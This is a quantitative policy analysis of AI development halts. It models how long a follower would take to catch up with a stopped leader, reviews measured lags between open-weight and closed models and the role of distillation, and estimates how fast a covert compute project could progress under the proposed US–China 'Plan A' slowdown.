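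## How followers catch up with a leader that has stopped

An outsider that starts behind the frontier can copy the leader's work while catching up. Gan treats copying and independent research as separate sources of progress, so the model can estimate how long a follower takes to reach the leader's level after the leader stops.

### The catch-up time

Let G be the capability gap between leader and follower. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of it, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. Once the leader halts, the gap changes at the rate

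dG/dt = −(a + δG).

The quantity G + a/δ then shrinks exponentially at rate δ. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt, and the follower draws level when it has fallen to a/δ. That happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a, so the catch-up time is

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ.

In the first section's example, the follower gained 1.25 points a month from its own research and another 3.75 points a month from copying when the gap was 30 points, so δ is 12.5 percent a month. The formula gives ln 4 / 0.125, which is the 11 months given there.

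If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, the leader also moved at a + δG₀, and the raw lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀). Writing u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the halt,

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

In this simple case, 1 + u equals the slowdown factor N, which is the leader's old speed divided by the follower's speed on its own. A follower with N = 2 needs 1.4 times the raw lead to catch up, one with N = 4 needs 1.8 times, and one with N = 10 needs 2.6 times. Even a follower that is very slow on its own can catch up fairly soon, because it covers most of the distance by copying.

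### A six-month lead and a year to catch up

Gan's main case has a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, so the ratio is 2. Solving the equation for u gives 3.9, which means that 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion when the leader stops. The next table shows the gap in this case over the year, in months of progress at the leader's former pace.

| Months since the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed, relative to before the halt | Share of progress from diffusion |
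|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100 percent | 80 percent |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45 percent | 55 percent |
| 9 | 0.8 | 30 percent | 33 percent |
| 12 | 0 | 20 percent | None |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Both inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for slowing American AI companies. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models (training its own models on their outputs) and using algorithms discovered in America. The 80 percent figure follows from the judgement that catching up takes a year, so citing it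 as evidence for that judgement would be circular.

The inference is also very sensitive to the raw lead. If the catch-up time is held at 12 months, a lead of four months implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress (N of about 17), and a lead of eight months implies 58 percent (N of about 2.4). An error of two months either way, which is well within the range of published estimates, is therefore the difference between a follower that makes almost no progress on its own and one that moves at over 40 percent of the leader's old speed.

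In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and better AI further speeds up research. The leader stops when it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. Fitting the model to the same two targets gives a δ of 10.6 percent a month and an initial diffusion share of 81 percent. The follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. This is lower than the 20 percent in the simple version because the follower only had to match the leader's speed of six months earlier, when the leader had half as much compute.

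Under a square-root law, a follower whose own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace has 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, so the leader has 58 times as much (k = 58). That follower is far weaker than the one in the reference case or the central estimate for China (k = 5.6). With k = 10 and a six-month lag, Gan's equations put the follower's own research at 32 percent of the leader's pace. The initial diffusion share then falls to 55 percent, and the catch-up time to about eight and a half months.

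So the year-long catch-up time is inconsistent with the chip counts unless something else slows the follower. Its chips might yield less research than their number suggests, or compute might matter more than a square-root law implies. The simulations in the previous section support the second explanation. They include the effect of smaller training runs and give an N between 3.5 and 8 for a tenfold cut, which means a pace of 12 to 29 percent. Gan's 13 percent is near the bottom of that range.

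### A leader that slows without stopping

A leader may prefer to slow down and keep its lead. Suppose it advances at a steady speed ν. The gap then changes at the rate ν − a − δG and moves toward a resting point where the two sides balance,

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

If ν is at least as large as a, the gap's resting point is zero or above, so the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the final milestone first. The condition doesn't depend on diffusion, because diffusion disappears as the gap closes.

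In the simple version of the six-month case, a is 20 percent of the leader's old speed. A leader that slows to half speed stays ahead indefinitely, but its lead shrinks toward 2.2 months of progress at its old speed. If it later stops completely, the follower catches up in less than seven months, compared with 12 if the leader had stopped at the start. A leader that slows to a tenth of its old speed falls behind after about 16 months, four months later than if it had stopped.

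In Gan's full model, when both sides' compute grows equally fast, a leader stays ahead if it devotes at least 0.86 percent of its compute to capability research. If it devotes only 0.5 percent to capability research and a quarter to safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because the calibration makes the follower's own research weak. To stay ahead, the leader must keep at least as much research compute as the follower, after adjusting for how productively each uses it. In the reference case, the leader originally had ten times the follower's research compute and spent half its chips on research, so it would have to keep about 5 percent of its chips on research.

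### Moving the frontier alone

Once it draws level, the follower has only its own research, which in Gan's calibration runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace.

If the leader stops for good at the Automated Coder milestone, the follower draws level 12 months after the halt. According to Gan's equations, it then reaches TED-AI, which surpasses top human experts in every field, in month 48. The leader would have got there in month 18 at full speed, so the halt delays TED-AI by two and a half years. The follower's research is more than seven times slower than the leader's on any given date, but it takes only twice as long to get from Automated Coder to TED-AI (three years instead of 18 months) because its compute keeps doubling every six months. If its compute had stayed at its level on the day of the halt, this would take about 20 years.

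With k = 10 in the same equations, the follower catches up after eight and a half months and reaches TED-AI in month 35, a delay of 17 months. The delay is 13 months shorter mainly because the follower is faster on its own. The shorter catch-up time accounts for less than four of those months.

A follower that overtakes the leader during a temporary halt can still reach TED-AI second, so the catch-up time alone doesn't show who will get there first. Gan describes a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes the frozen frontier after a year and leads for the next two, but by the end of the halt it has covered only about a fifth of the distance from Automated Coder to TED-AI on the model's capability scale. The leader then restarts with all the chips it has accumulated and reaches TED-AI in month 39.6, before the follower. A government that fears a rival's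 temporary lead would still regard this as a defeat, because the rival could use its lead during those two years.

### How far behind followers are today

Observed lags give some evidence on these numbers. Most of the recent measurements compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also partly reflects the gap between the United States and China.

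On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first public closed model to score at least as high on an index combining many tests was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. On this measure, China is at most about three months behind, and less if a Chinese company had a better closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

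The lag of open-weight models depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open model. Raschka found lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The lag is shortest at release, so an average over time is longer. Epoch AI found on its own index that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on task length.

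Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In September, it put the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two slightly earlier Chinese models performed like closed models released four to seven months before them.

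How far a model appears to trail the frontier can depend on the test. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But in a joint British and American evaluation of its cyber capabilities (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), it scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

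Developers can tune models to well-known tests, which makes followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Benchmark scores may especially overstate the abilities of distilled models, since Epoch AI warns that these models tend to do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general.

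Epoch AI has the longest consistent series comparing Chinese and American models. It shows an average gap of seven months since 2023, but it ends around December 2025. Newer measures suggest a gap of three to seven months in late 2026, depending on the task, which overlaps with the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months. Gan's figure of six months is reasonable, though an all-round index would support a shorter gap.

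These lags compare only public models, and a leader may have a much better model that it hasn't released, which would count towards its raw lead on the day of a halt. A lag in months also shrinks whenever the frontier speeds up, even if the capability gap stays the same. AISI's cyber lag was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since fallen to four to seven. If the frontier now covers in four months what used to take it six, the capability gap may not have narrowed. The time a follower needs to catch up after a halt depends on that gap and the follower's own speed, but a lag in months also reflects how fast the leader was moving.

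### How followers copy

Distillation is probably the most powerful way for followers to catch up. Epoch AI examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after DeepSeek had trained them on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much compute in the main stage of training to match their scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, and over a hundred times as much to match their scores on a test of competition mathematics. The reduction is smaller across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, but its developers also used other improvements, so distillation reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six in that case.

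Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distill R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

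In the lag formula, a tenfold gap in effective compute corresponded to a lag of ten months at the growth rates used there. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the remaining gap is 3.3-fold and the lag is about five months, in the middle of the observed range. On these assumptions, copying makes the observed lag about half of what the difference in compute would otherwise cause.

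Some observers think distillation matters less. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that distillation contributed at most a relatively small part to Kimi K3, and attributes the model's success to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments. Moonshot's training data are not public, so this judgement rests on the finished model. Even if it is right, Moonshot still benefited from diffusion, because it built on ingredients that others had found first.

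Ideas spread through publications, leaks and conversation, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several other companies had their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

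But Epoch AI points out that even a lab with perfect knowledge of a rival's methods would still have to carry out a training run, which might take three months. Gan's equation leaves out this wait because it has diffusion act immediately. The wait matters most when catch-up times are short, since a follower three months behind that could copy everything would still need about three months to train its copy.

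Researchers who change jobs can carry methods that no paper describes. At present, researchers are drawn mostly toward the leaders. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Frontier companies can also learn from their rivals' open models by reading the papers and studying the weights.

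A halt would affect these channels differently. If the leader keeps serving customers, followers can go on distilling its last public model, but they won't have a better one to distill next year. The AI Futures Project says one benefit of an American slowdown is that China would have weaker models to distill and fewer new algorithms to steal. Followers can't distill a model that the leader never released, so the last part of the gap might close more slowly than a constant δ implies. The gap might close faster if the halt puts researchers out of work and some of them join a follower. Stealing the leader's model weights would close most of the gap at once.

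### The same lag from two different followers

During a race, the gap settles where the follower's total speed equals the leader's speed, v. In Gan's simple model that means v = a + δG, and the follower's lag is

G / v = (1 − a/v) / δ.

A follower's lag depends on two unknowns, how quickly it copies the leader and how much research it does itself. A follower three months behind may copy quickly and do little research, or copy slowly and do a lot, and these two kinds of follower behave alike until the leader stops.

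| | Mostly copies | Mostly does its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Own research, as a share of the leader's speed | 10 percent | 70 percent |
| Share of the gap copied each month | 30 percent | 10 percent |
| Lag during the race | 3 months | 3 months |
| Catch-up time after a halt | 7.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Delay of a milestone the leader was a year from reaching | 9.6 years | 9 months |

The delays use the basic formula with constant speeds. Growing compute would shorten the first one a great deal, but the contrast would remain. With a three-month lag, a halt could achieve very little or a lot.

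China's lag of only a few months is weak evidence for the common conclusion that an American halt would gain only a few months. The conclusion would follow if China did nearly all of its own research. But fast copying would also produce a short lag, and a follower that mostly copies slows down most when the leader stops. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes the same objection and suggests asking instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a part derived from the United States and a homegrown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data.

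Their second part is broader than Gan's diffusion term. It includes smuggled chips, training environments bought from American firms, and the help Chinese researchers get from using American models in their own work. A halt wouldn't necessarily end any of these. Smuggled chips would keep working, and American models would keep speeding up Chinese programmers if they stayed online. Such contributions raise *a* rather than δ, so a modeler who counted them as copying would overestimate the delay.

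### Separating copying from independent research

The most direct evidence of how much a follower relies on copying would come from watching it approach a leader that has stopped. In Gan's model, a follower that relies on copying slows steadily as the gap closes, while one that relies on its own research hardly slows. The training pauses in the summer of 2026 were much too short to show this difference, and only some of the leading companies paused. With Gan's six-month lead, a follower that relies on copying would have slowed by only about 9 percent after three weeks.

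Past releases offer a rougher version of the test, since the frontier moves in jumps. SemiAnalysis traces several rounds in which open models caught up with one closed model and then fell behind the next. Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, long after GPT-4 had come out, and DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o that December, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of four benchmarks. If followers usually slow down just below the leader's latest model and speed up again after its next release, copying probably accounts for most of their progress. The slowdown could also have other causes, such as benchmarks that become harder to improve on near the maximum score.

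Comparing training compute at equal capability gives another clue to how much followers rely on copying. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 has almost exactly the same capability score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Claude took about eight times as much, 3.3 × 10^25. Ordinary algorithmic progress of tenfold a year would account for a factor of 1.8 in three months. Copying might explain some of the rest, but so might better methods of DeepSeek's own or errors in the compute estimates. The comparison also leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for experiments, which would include any independent research.

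Developers could settle part of the question by training one model with a stronger model's outputs and another without them, then measuring how much extra compute the second needs to reach the same overall capability. Outside researchers can do this at small scale with open models. Only the Chinese companies know how much of the training data for their largest models came from American systems, although American companies could estimate how much has passed through suspicious accounts.

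A policy that closes one channel creates a natural experiment. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November 2026, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind during a crackdown on distillation. In the formula above, halving δ eventually doubles the lag, so a large and lasting increase would be good evidence that copying had kept the lag short. The increase would be slow to appear. With Gan's six-month lead, halving δ from 13 to about 7 percent a month would raise the lag to only eight months after half a year.

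The crackdown's effect is also hard to isolate, because export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips are holding back the same developers at the same time. Those two constraints affect a, while the crackdown mainly affects δ. Comparing tasks might help to separate the effects. A shortage of chips should hurt a Chinese developer on most tasks, whereas losing access to the outputs of American models should hurt it most on the tasks where it had relied on them. Comparing companies with similar chips but different access to American models would be even better, if such companies could be identified.

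## Estimates for a small covert project

A covert project inside a country that has signed the halt can start with that country's best models and methods, so it begins at or near the frontier. But its compute is limited to the chips that inspectors don't know about. The AI Futures Project made the most detailed estimate of how long such a project would take, as part of Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that it proposed on July 9, 2026.

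### What Plan A would do

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, but the two governments delay it to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the reasoning as being that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development instead of a race.

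The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them into data centers that both can audit. After a brief, complete halt, AI companies resume training models in these data centers under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human geniuses and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

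Plan A is therefore more a long slowdown than a halt, and the legal programs keep producing advances that a covert project could copy. The plan makes copying easier through what it calls total research transparency, under which companies publish all their training code and algorithms and keep only model weights and some data secret. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback because it considers algorithms very hard to keep secret anyway. It wants most legal progress to come from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

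According to Timewell (2026), team member Halstead led the modeling of covert projects, and the team was still correcting its supplements in late September. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions published the day after the scenario, says that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### From half a percent of the world's compute to a thirtieth of a lab's

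The published figures for the size of a covert project look inconsistent at first. The 80 percent interval for a competent Chinese project is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of world AI compute when the deal starts. One co-author gives a median of roughly 0.5 percent. The discussion of the AI Futures Project's research list gives a median of 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of detection. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e out of about 200 million worldwide. The group has described a covert project as having about one-thirtieth as much compute as the leading labs had before the deal.

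Growth in the world's stock of chips explains part of the mismatch. If 1.5 million H100e is 0.5 percent of the stock, the total is 300 million. The 200 million figure is for the start of 2029. AI 2027 forecasts growth of 2.25-fold a year, which would turn 200 million into 300 million in six months, so both totals fit a deal that takes effect in mid-2029. Neither total looks too high. Sales had reached 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and growth of 2.6-fold a year from there would give about 350 million by the start of 2029.

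The project in the scenario has 500,000 H100e, which is 0.25 percent of 200 million. That is half the median share but well inside the interval.

The factor of 30 compares the project with one lab, while the percentages compare it with the whole world. If the project had 0.5 percent of world compute, the world would have 200 times as much compute as the project. A leading lab with 15 percent, the upper end of the estimate for OpenAI in 2025, would have only 30 times as much.

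That comparison counts every chip the lab had, including those that served customers. A covert project has no customers, so it can use all its chips for research. If the leader used half its compute for research, k is half the value calculated from all chips.

| Covert project's share of world compute | H100e, in a world of 300 million | Leader's total compute ÷ project's | Leader's research compute ÷ project's (k) |
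|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 300,000 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.25 percent | 750,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.5 percent | 1.5 million | 30 | 15 |
| 1.4 percent | 4.2 million | 11 | 5 |

A factor of 30 therefore fits the median project in a comparison of all chips, and the scenario's project in a comparison of research compute alone. In terms of research compute, the median project has k = 15, close to the reference case. It could still perform like a project with k = 30 if it got half as much research out of each chip, which is plausible for a program that can't recruit openly or buy replacement parts.

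The leading lab's share of compute affects k as much as the project's share does. Every value of k in the table would double if the leading lab had 30 percent of world compute by 2029, and would fall by a third if it had only 10 percent.

In reply to a reader who doubted that cheating would take so long, a member of the AI Futures Project compared the covert project's 500,000 H100e with the 200 million worldwide, about half of which goes to research. The project would therefore have 1/200 of the compute used for all legal research. The pace before the deal depended on the leading lab, so k = 30 is a better starting point than 200. But the leader also learned from its competitors' experiments, so a covert project that lost access to other labs' work would be worse off than k = 30 implies. Under total research transparency, it would keep most of that access.

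### A slowdown of about fourteen

The group's simulations cover a tenfold cut in research compute, for which N is about 6. If N rises as k^0.78, as it would with a constant elasticity, k = 30 gives

N = 30^0.78 ≈ 14.

This is an extrapolation, since the published simulations stop at k = 10. Extending the ends of the 80 percent interval the same way gives a range of about 6 to 22. N is about 8 for the median project (k = 15) and between 3 and 4 for a project at the top of the size range (k = 5).

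The extrapolation may understate the slowdown, because a developer with a thirtieth of the compute has to test ideas in much smaller experiments and so could overlook many useful methods. That problem is less serious if the developer can read about methods that legal programs have already tested at full scale.

In the scenario, the deal is fully in place by early 2030. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated that the branch with the covert project implies TED-AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The companies would have reached superintelligence in 2031 if they had kept racing, so the commenter asked why one year of work should take the project more than ten years. If N is 14, one year of progress takes 14 years and the project finishes in 2044, as in the scenario.

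The agreement is partly luck, because two corrections of similar size offset each other. N applies to a leader with frozen inputs, which would have needed more than a year, perhaps 18 months, and the covert project would then need 21 years. Methods leaked from the legal programs would shorten that time.

Another participant in the discussion understood that chips mostly break after about five years of use, and a covert project may be unable to replace them. If a fifth of the chips failed every year and research speed fell in line with k^0.78, the project would never complete more than about six years' worth of work at its starting speed, so it would never finish a task that would take 14 years at that speed. If only 5 percent failed each year, the task would take about 20 years. Better evidence on how long AI chips last would narrow the estimate a good deal, at least for projects that need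 a decade or more.

### More than a decade, 10 percent and 20 percent

According to Alexander's summary of the group's results, the plan leaves at most 1.5 percent of chips unaccounted for, and a military project using all of them would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

The estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade doesn't fit well with its having 1.5 percent of world compute. That share is a tenth of the leader's total compute, or a fifth of its research compute, which gives an N between 3.5 and 6. For the project to need ten years, the leader would have to be between 1.7 and 2.9 years from the milestone with its inputs frozen. That is possible, but the estimate is much safer for a project of the scenario's size, a sixth as large.

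A member of the group put the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. The estimate comes from a fuller model of AI progress and detection, but a rough calculation can come close. In the scenario, TED-AI arrives in 2043, 13 years after the start. To reach it before 2040, the project would have to be at least 1.3 times as fast, which requires N below about 11. If the interval from 6 to 22 is right, the chance that the project is that fast is about one in three.

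The project would also have to stay hidden. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant thought it over 70 percent likely that spies would find a covert project under a stricter plan, in which governments dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips. Nobody there gave a figure for Plan A itself. If the same figure held for Plan A, multiplying one third by the remaining 30 percent would give 10 percent. The match is weak evidence, since the second factor is one person's guess about a different plan, and larger projects would be both faster and easier to find. But the calculation shows that the result depends heavily on detection, without which the risk would be about three times as high.

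One co-author gives a higher estimate, about 20 percent, that a covert project either overtakes the legal programs or is on track to do so, which could force the participants to abandon their limits. For example, a project that inspectors discovered in 2038, a year before it would have succeeded, would count toward the 20 percent but not the 10. The same co-author thinks it possible that neither government will attempt a large covert project. The 10 and 20 percent estimates are both well below the 50 percent chance the group gives to the deal breaking down or badly degrading within ten years.

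Even a covert project that fails can shorten the delay a halt produces. If the other side discovers the project and resumes racing, the delay ends on the day of discovery, however slow the project was.

### How much progress would leak

The same co-author estimated how much of the legal programs' progress a covert project could obtain and use under three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, the legal programs publish their code and algorithms. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers see them inside a long-term isolated facility and pass on only safety information that both sides have agreed to release. Under algorithmic security, almost nothing gets out. The estimates assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute.

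| | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Model weights that leak | Total progress leaked and usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67 percent | 10 percent | 38 percent |
| Filtered transparency | 47 percent | 1 percent | 24 percent |
| Algorithmic security | 14 percent | 0.1 percent | 7 percent |

The published version labels the first column as the fraction *defended*, which must be a slip. The totals come out right only if the column gives the fraction leaked:

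- total research transparency: 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10 = 38.5
- filtered transparency: 0.5 × 47 + 0.5 × 1 = 24
- algorithmic security: 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 7.05

With the published label, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 percent, and the policy that publishes everything would leak the least. The second column in the original does give the fraction defended (90, 99 and 99.9 percent), so the table above subtracts those figures from 100.

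Model weights stand for the half of progress that comes from training compute, because a thief who copies a trained model benefits from all the computation that went into it. An average of 10 percent may describe this risk poorly, since a thief usually gets a whole model or nothing. The figure may be closer to a one-in-ten chance of losing almost everything. A covert project that stole a model near the ceiling would be much closer to TED-AI than these averages suggest.

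To convert the leaked share into time, we can assume that the legal programs reach roughly the level of TED-AI in the mid-2030s, as Plan A intends, and that the covert project has to do only the work that doesn't leak. With N = 14, this gives the following results.

| | Years needed if the leader was 12 months away | Years needed if the leader was 18 months away |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing leaks | 14 | 21 |
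| Algorithmic security (7 percent) | 13 | 20 |
| Filtered transparency (24 percent) | 11 | 16 |
| Total research transparency (38 percent) | 9 | 13 |

The times in the column headings assume the leader's inputs were frozen. The thirteen years in the bottom right is the scenario's own figure for TED-AI. With the shorter distance and the same openness, the project finishes in 2039, just inside the decade Plan A is meant to provide. In this calculation, publishing everything shortens the delay by five to eight years compared with no leaks. The AI Futures Project thinks openness is worth the lost delay because outside experts could then check whether the legal AI systems are safe.

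The plan can reduce leakage without more secrecy by changing where progress comes from. If three quarters of legal progress came from compute instead of half, total research transparency would leak 0.25 × 67 + 0.75 × 10, or about 24 percent, the same as filtered transparency leaks with the even split. The AI Futures Project also wants to encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, since a small project would gain little from reading about them. If most algorithmic gains are of this kind, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests on thin evidence, a leak would help a project with few chips less than the leakage percentage implies.

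A covert project might also try to use legal AI systems for its research, since by the mid-2030s AI as good as top human experts would be widespread. The group expects monitoring of the legal data centers to make this very hard. If the monitoring failed, the project would gain a great deal of research labor without using any of its own chips for it, but it would still be short of compute for experiments and training runs.

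The AI Futures Project expects a small project to move slowly without such help, judging by its reply to a reader who proposed a stricter plan of destroying the factories that make advanced chips and many of the chips themselves. The reply imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips that had improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040 and was a few years from fully automating AI research. That is a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year, compared with 3 or more at the frontier before the halt. With so few chips, k would be about 150 if the leader had 15 million H100e for research. Even such slow progress could put the project ahead, because everyone else would have stopped.

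### A method that needs little compute

All these estimates assume that advanced AI will keep needing a lot of compute. A critic of Plan A, commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the field is waiting for a new paradigm that will come from small experiments. He thinks that once it exists, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

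A comment on the AI Futures Project's research list made a similar argument with numbers. If running a human brain takes about one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, roughly what one H100 can do, the median covert project could run 1.5 million simulated brains. A single brain running 100 times faster than a human one would need about 100 H100s and would live through 25 years of education in three months. A project with 100 H100s is 1/15,000 the size of the median one, far too small to show up in any estimate of k.

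Nobody knows how to build such a system, and a figure for raw computing speed doesn't show how the brain learns. But a much smaller discovery would be enough to change the estimate greatly. If a new method made each chip ten times as productive for both experiments and training, without making later improvements harder to find, a project with k = 30 would work as if k were 3, and N would fall from 14 to about 2.4. Even a threefold gain would reduce N to 6. The legal programs would have the same method, but they would have agreed not to use it to exceed the ceiling.

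The group's defenders reply that sudden architectural breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The defenders would worry more if somebody could explain why Plan A would increase the effort going into such discoveries, and they accept that advances in neuroscience might make the discoveries easier.

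The reply gives some reason to doubt that such a discovery is probable. It is a weaker reason to leave the possibility out of the estimate, because a covert project has a decade or more to benefit from a discovery. If the chance of a suitable breakthrough were 1 percent a year, it would be about 10 percent over ten years, which is as large as the group's whole estimate for an undetected project reaching TED-AI before 2040. At 3 percent a year, the ten-year chance would be 26 percent.

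Plan A is also a reason to expect more discoveries than past base rates suggest, because those rates come from a world with far fewer researchers. As Alexander describes it, the plan puts millions to billions of genius-level AI systems to work in the 2030s, some of them on science and medicine. The rules limit AI research on legal compute, but medical research that nobody has any reason to restrict could still advance neuroscience.

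The critic proposes forbidding researchers to publish or share advances in learning algorithms. That might delay a breakthrough, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a covert project from using one. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sit in each other's labs, both governments will learn of any very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. Kokotajlo was open to a stricter version of the plan but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

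One participant proposed that the plan's main warning sign be the amount of compute frontier AI needs, which the parties would measure continually instead of assuming. Each year, they could find the least compute needed to reproduce a model from before the deal. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a training run that once needed the leader's full compute budget would need only a thirtieth of it after about three years. At tenfold a year, this would take a year and a half. A sudden drop in the measured amount would mean that hidden chips had become more dangerous, even if nobody had hidden more of them.

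## How the start and length of a halt change the delay

The slowdown factor N compares the outsider with the leader on the day a halt begins. That comparison becomes less useful as the halt goes on, because the outsider may keep adding chips and better methods may reduce the compute a given model needs. The starting date also matters because it determines how much progress remains and how good the outsider's AI already is.

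### An outsider that keeps adding chips

In Gan's progress law, a developer's speed is its research capacity (research compute raised to the power ε) multiplied by how productive research is at its current level of AI. Two developers at the same capability are equally productive, so any difference in their speed comes from research capacity. Capacity grows at a rate γ. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and ε = 0.5, so capacity doubles every year.

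Suppose the outsider is level with the frontier when the leader stops, and the leader would have needed another Δ months to reach a milestone.

1. Because its capacity was growing, the leader would have done more than Δ months of research at its starting capacity. The total is (e^(γΔ) − 1)/γ months' worth.
2. The outsider has 1/N of the leader's capacity, so the same work amounts to N times as many months at the outsider's own starting capacity.
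3. If the outsider's capacity also grows at rate γ, it completes (e^(γT) − 1)/γ months' worth in T months. Setting this equal to the work required gives

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + N(e^(γΔ) − 1)].

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) derives the same formula for a lab that limits its own research. A lab that cuts research from 50 to 7.7 percent of its compute has an N of about 2.5 and takes 30 months to make the progress it would otherwise make in 18. Gan does not apply the formula to a partial halt, so the results below are new calculations from the progress law.

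For k = 10, the square-root rule gives N = √10, or about 3.2. Gan's figure for Δ, the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed, is 18 months. The same progress would take 32 months at the leader's starting research capacity, or 100 months at the outsider's. An outsider whose capacity doubles every year finishes in 33 months, a delay of 15 months. If its capacity is frozen, it takes 100 months, a delay of 82 months.

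The delay falls in between for an outsider that can add a few chips. If its stock grew 20 percent a year, the upper estimate for what Huawei's 2026 output adds to the chips inside China, it would arrive after 74 months, a delay of 56 months. Even a modest supply of new chips shortens the delay by more than two years.

When both developers' compute grows at the same rate, the delay can't exceed the time compute takes to grow tenfold, no matter how far away the milestone is. At Gan's growth rate, that limit is 20 months. World AI compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, which is slower than Gan assumes. If both developers' compute grows at that rate and Δ stays at 18 months, the delay rises from 15 months to 19.

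The simulations that also count the outsider's smaller training runs give a median N of 6, which would make the delay 25 months at Gan's growth rate.

### Halts that end
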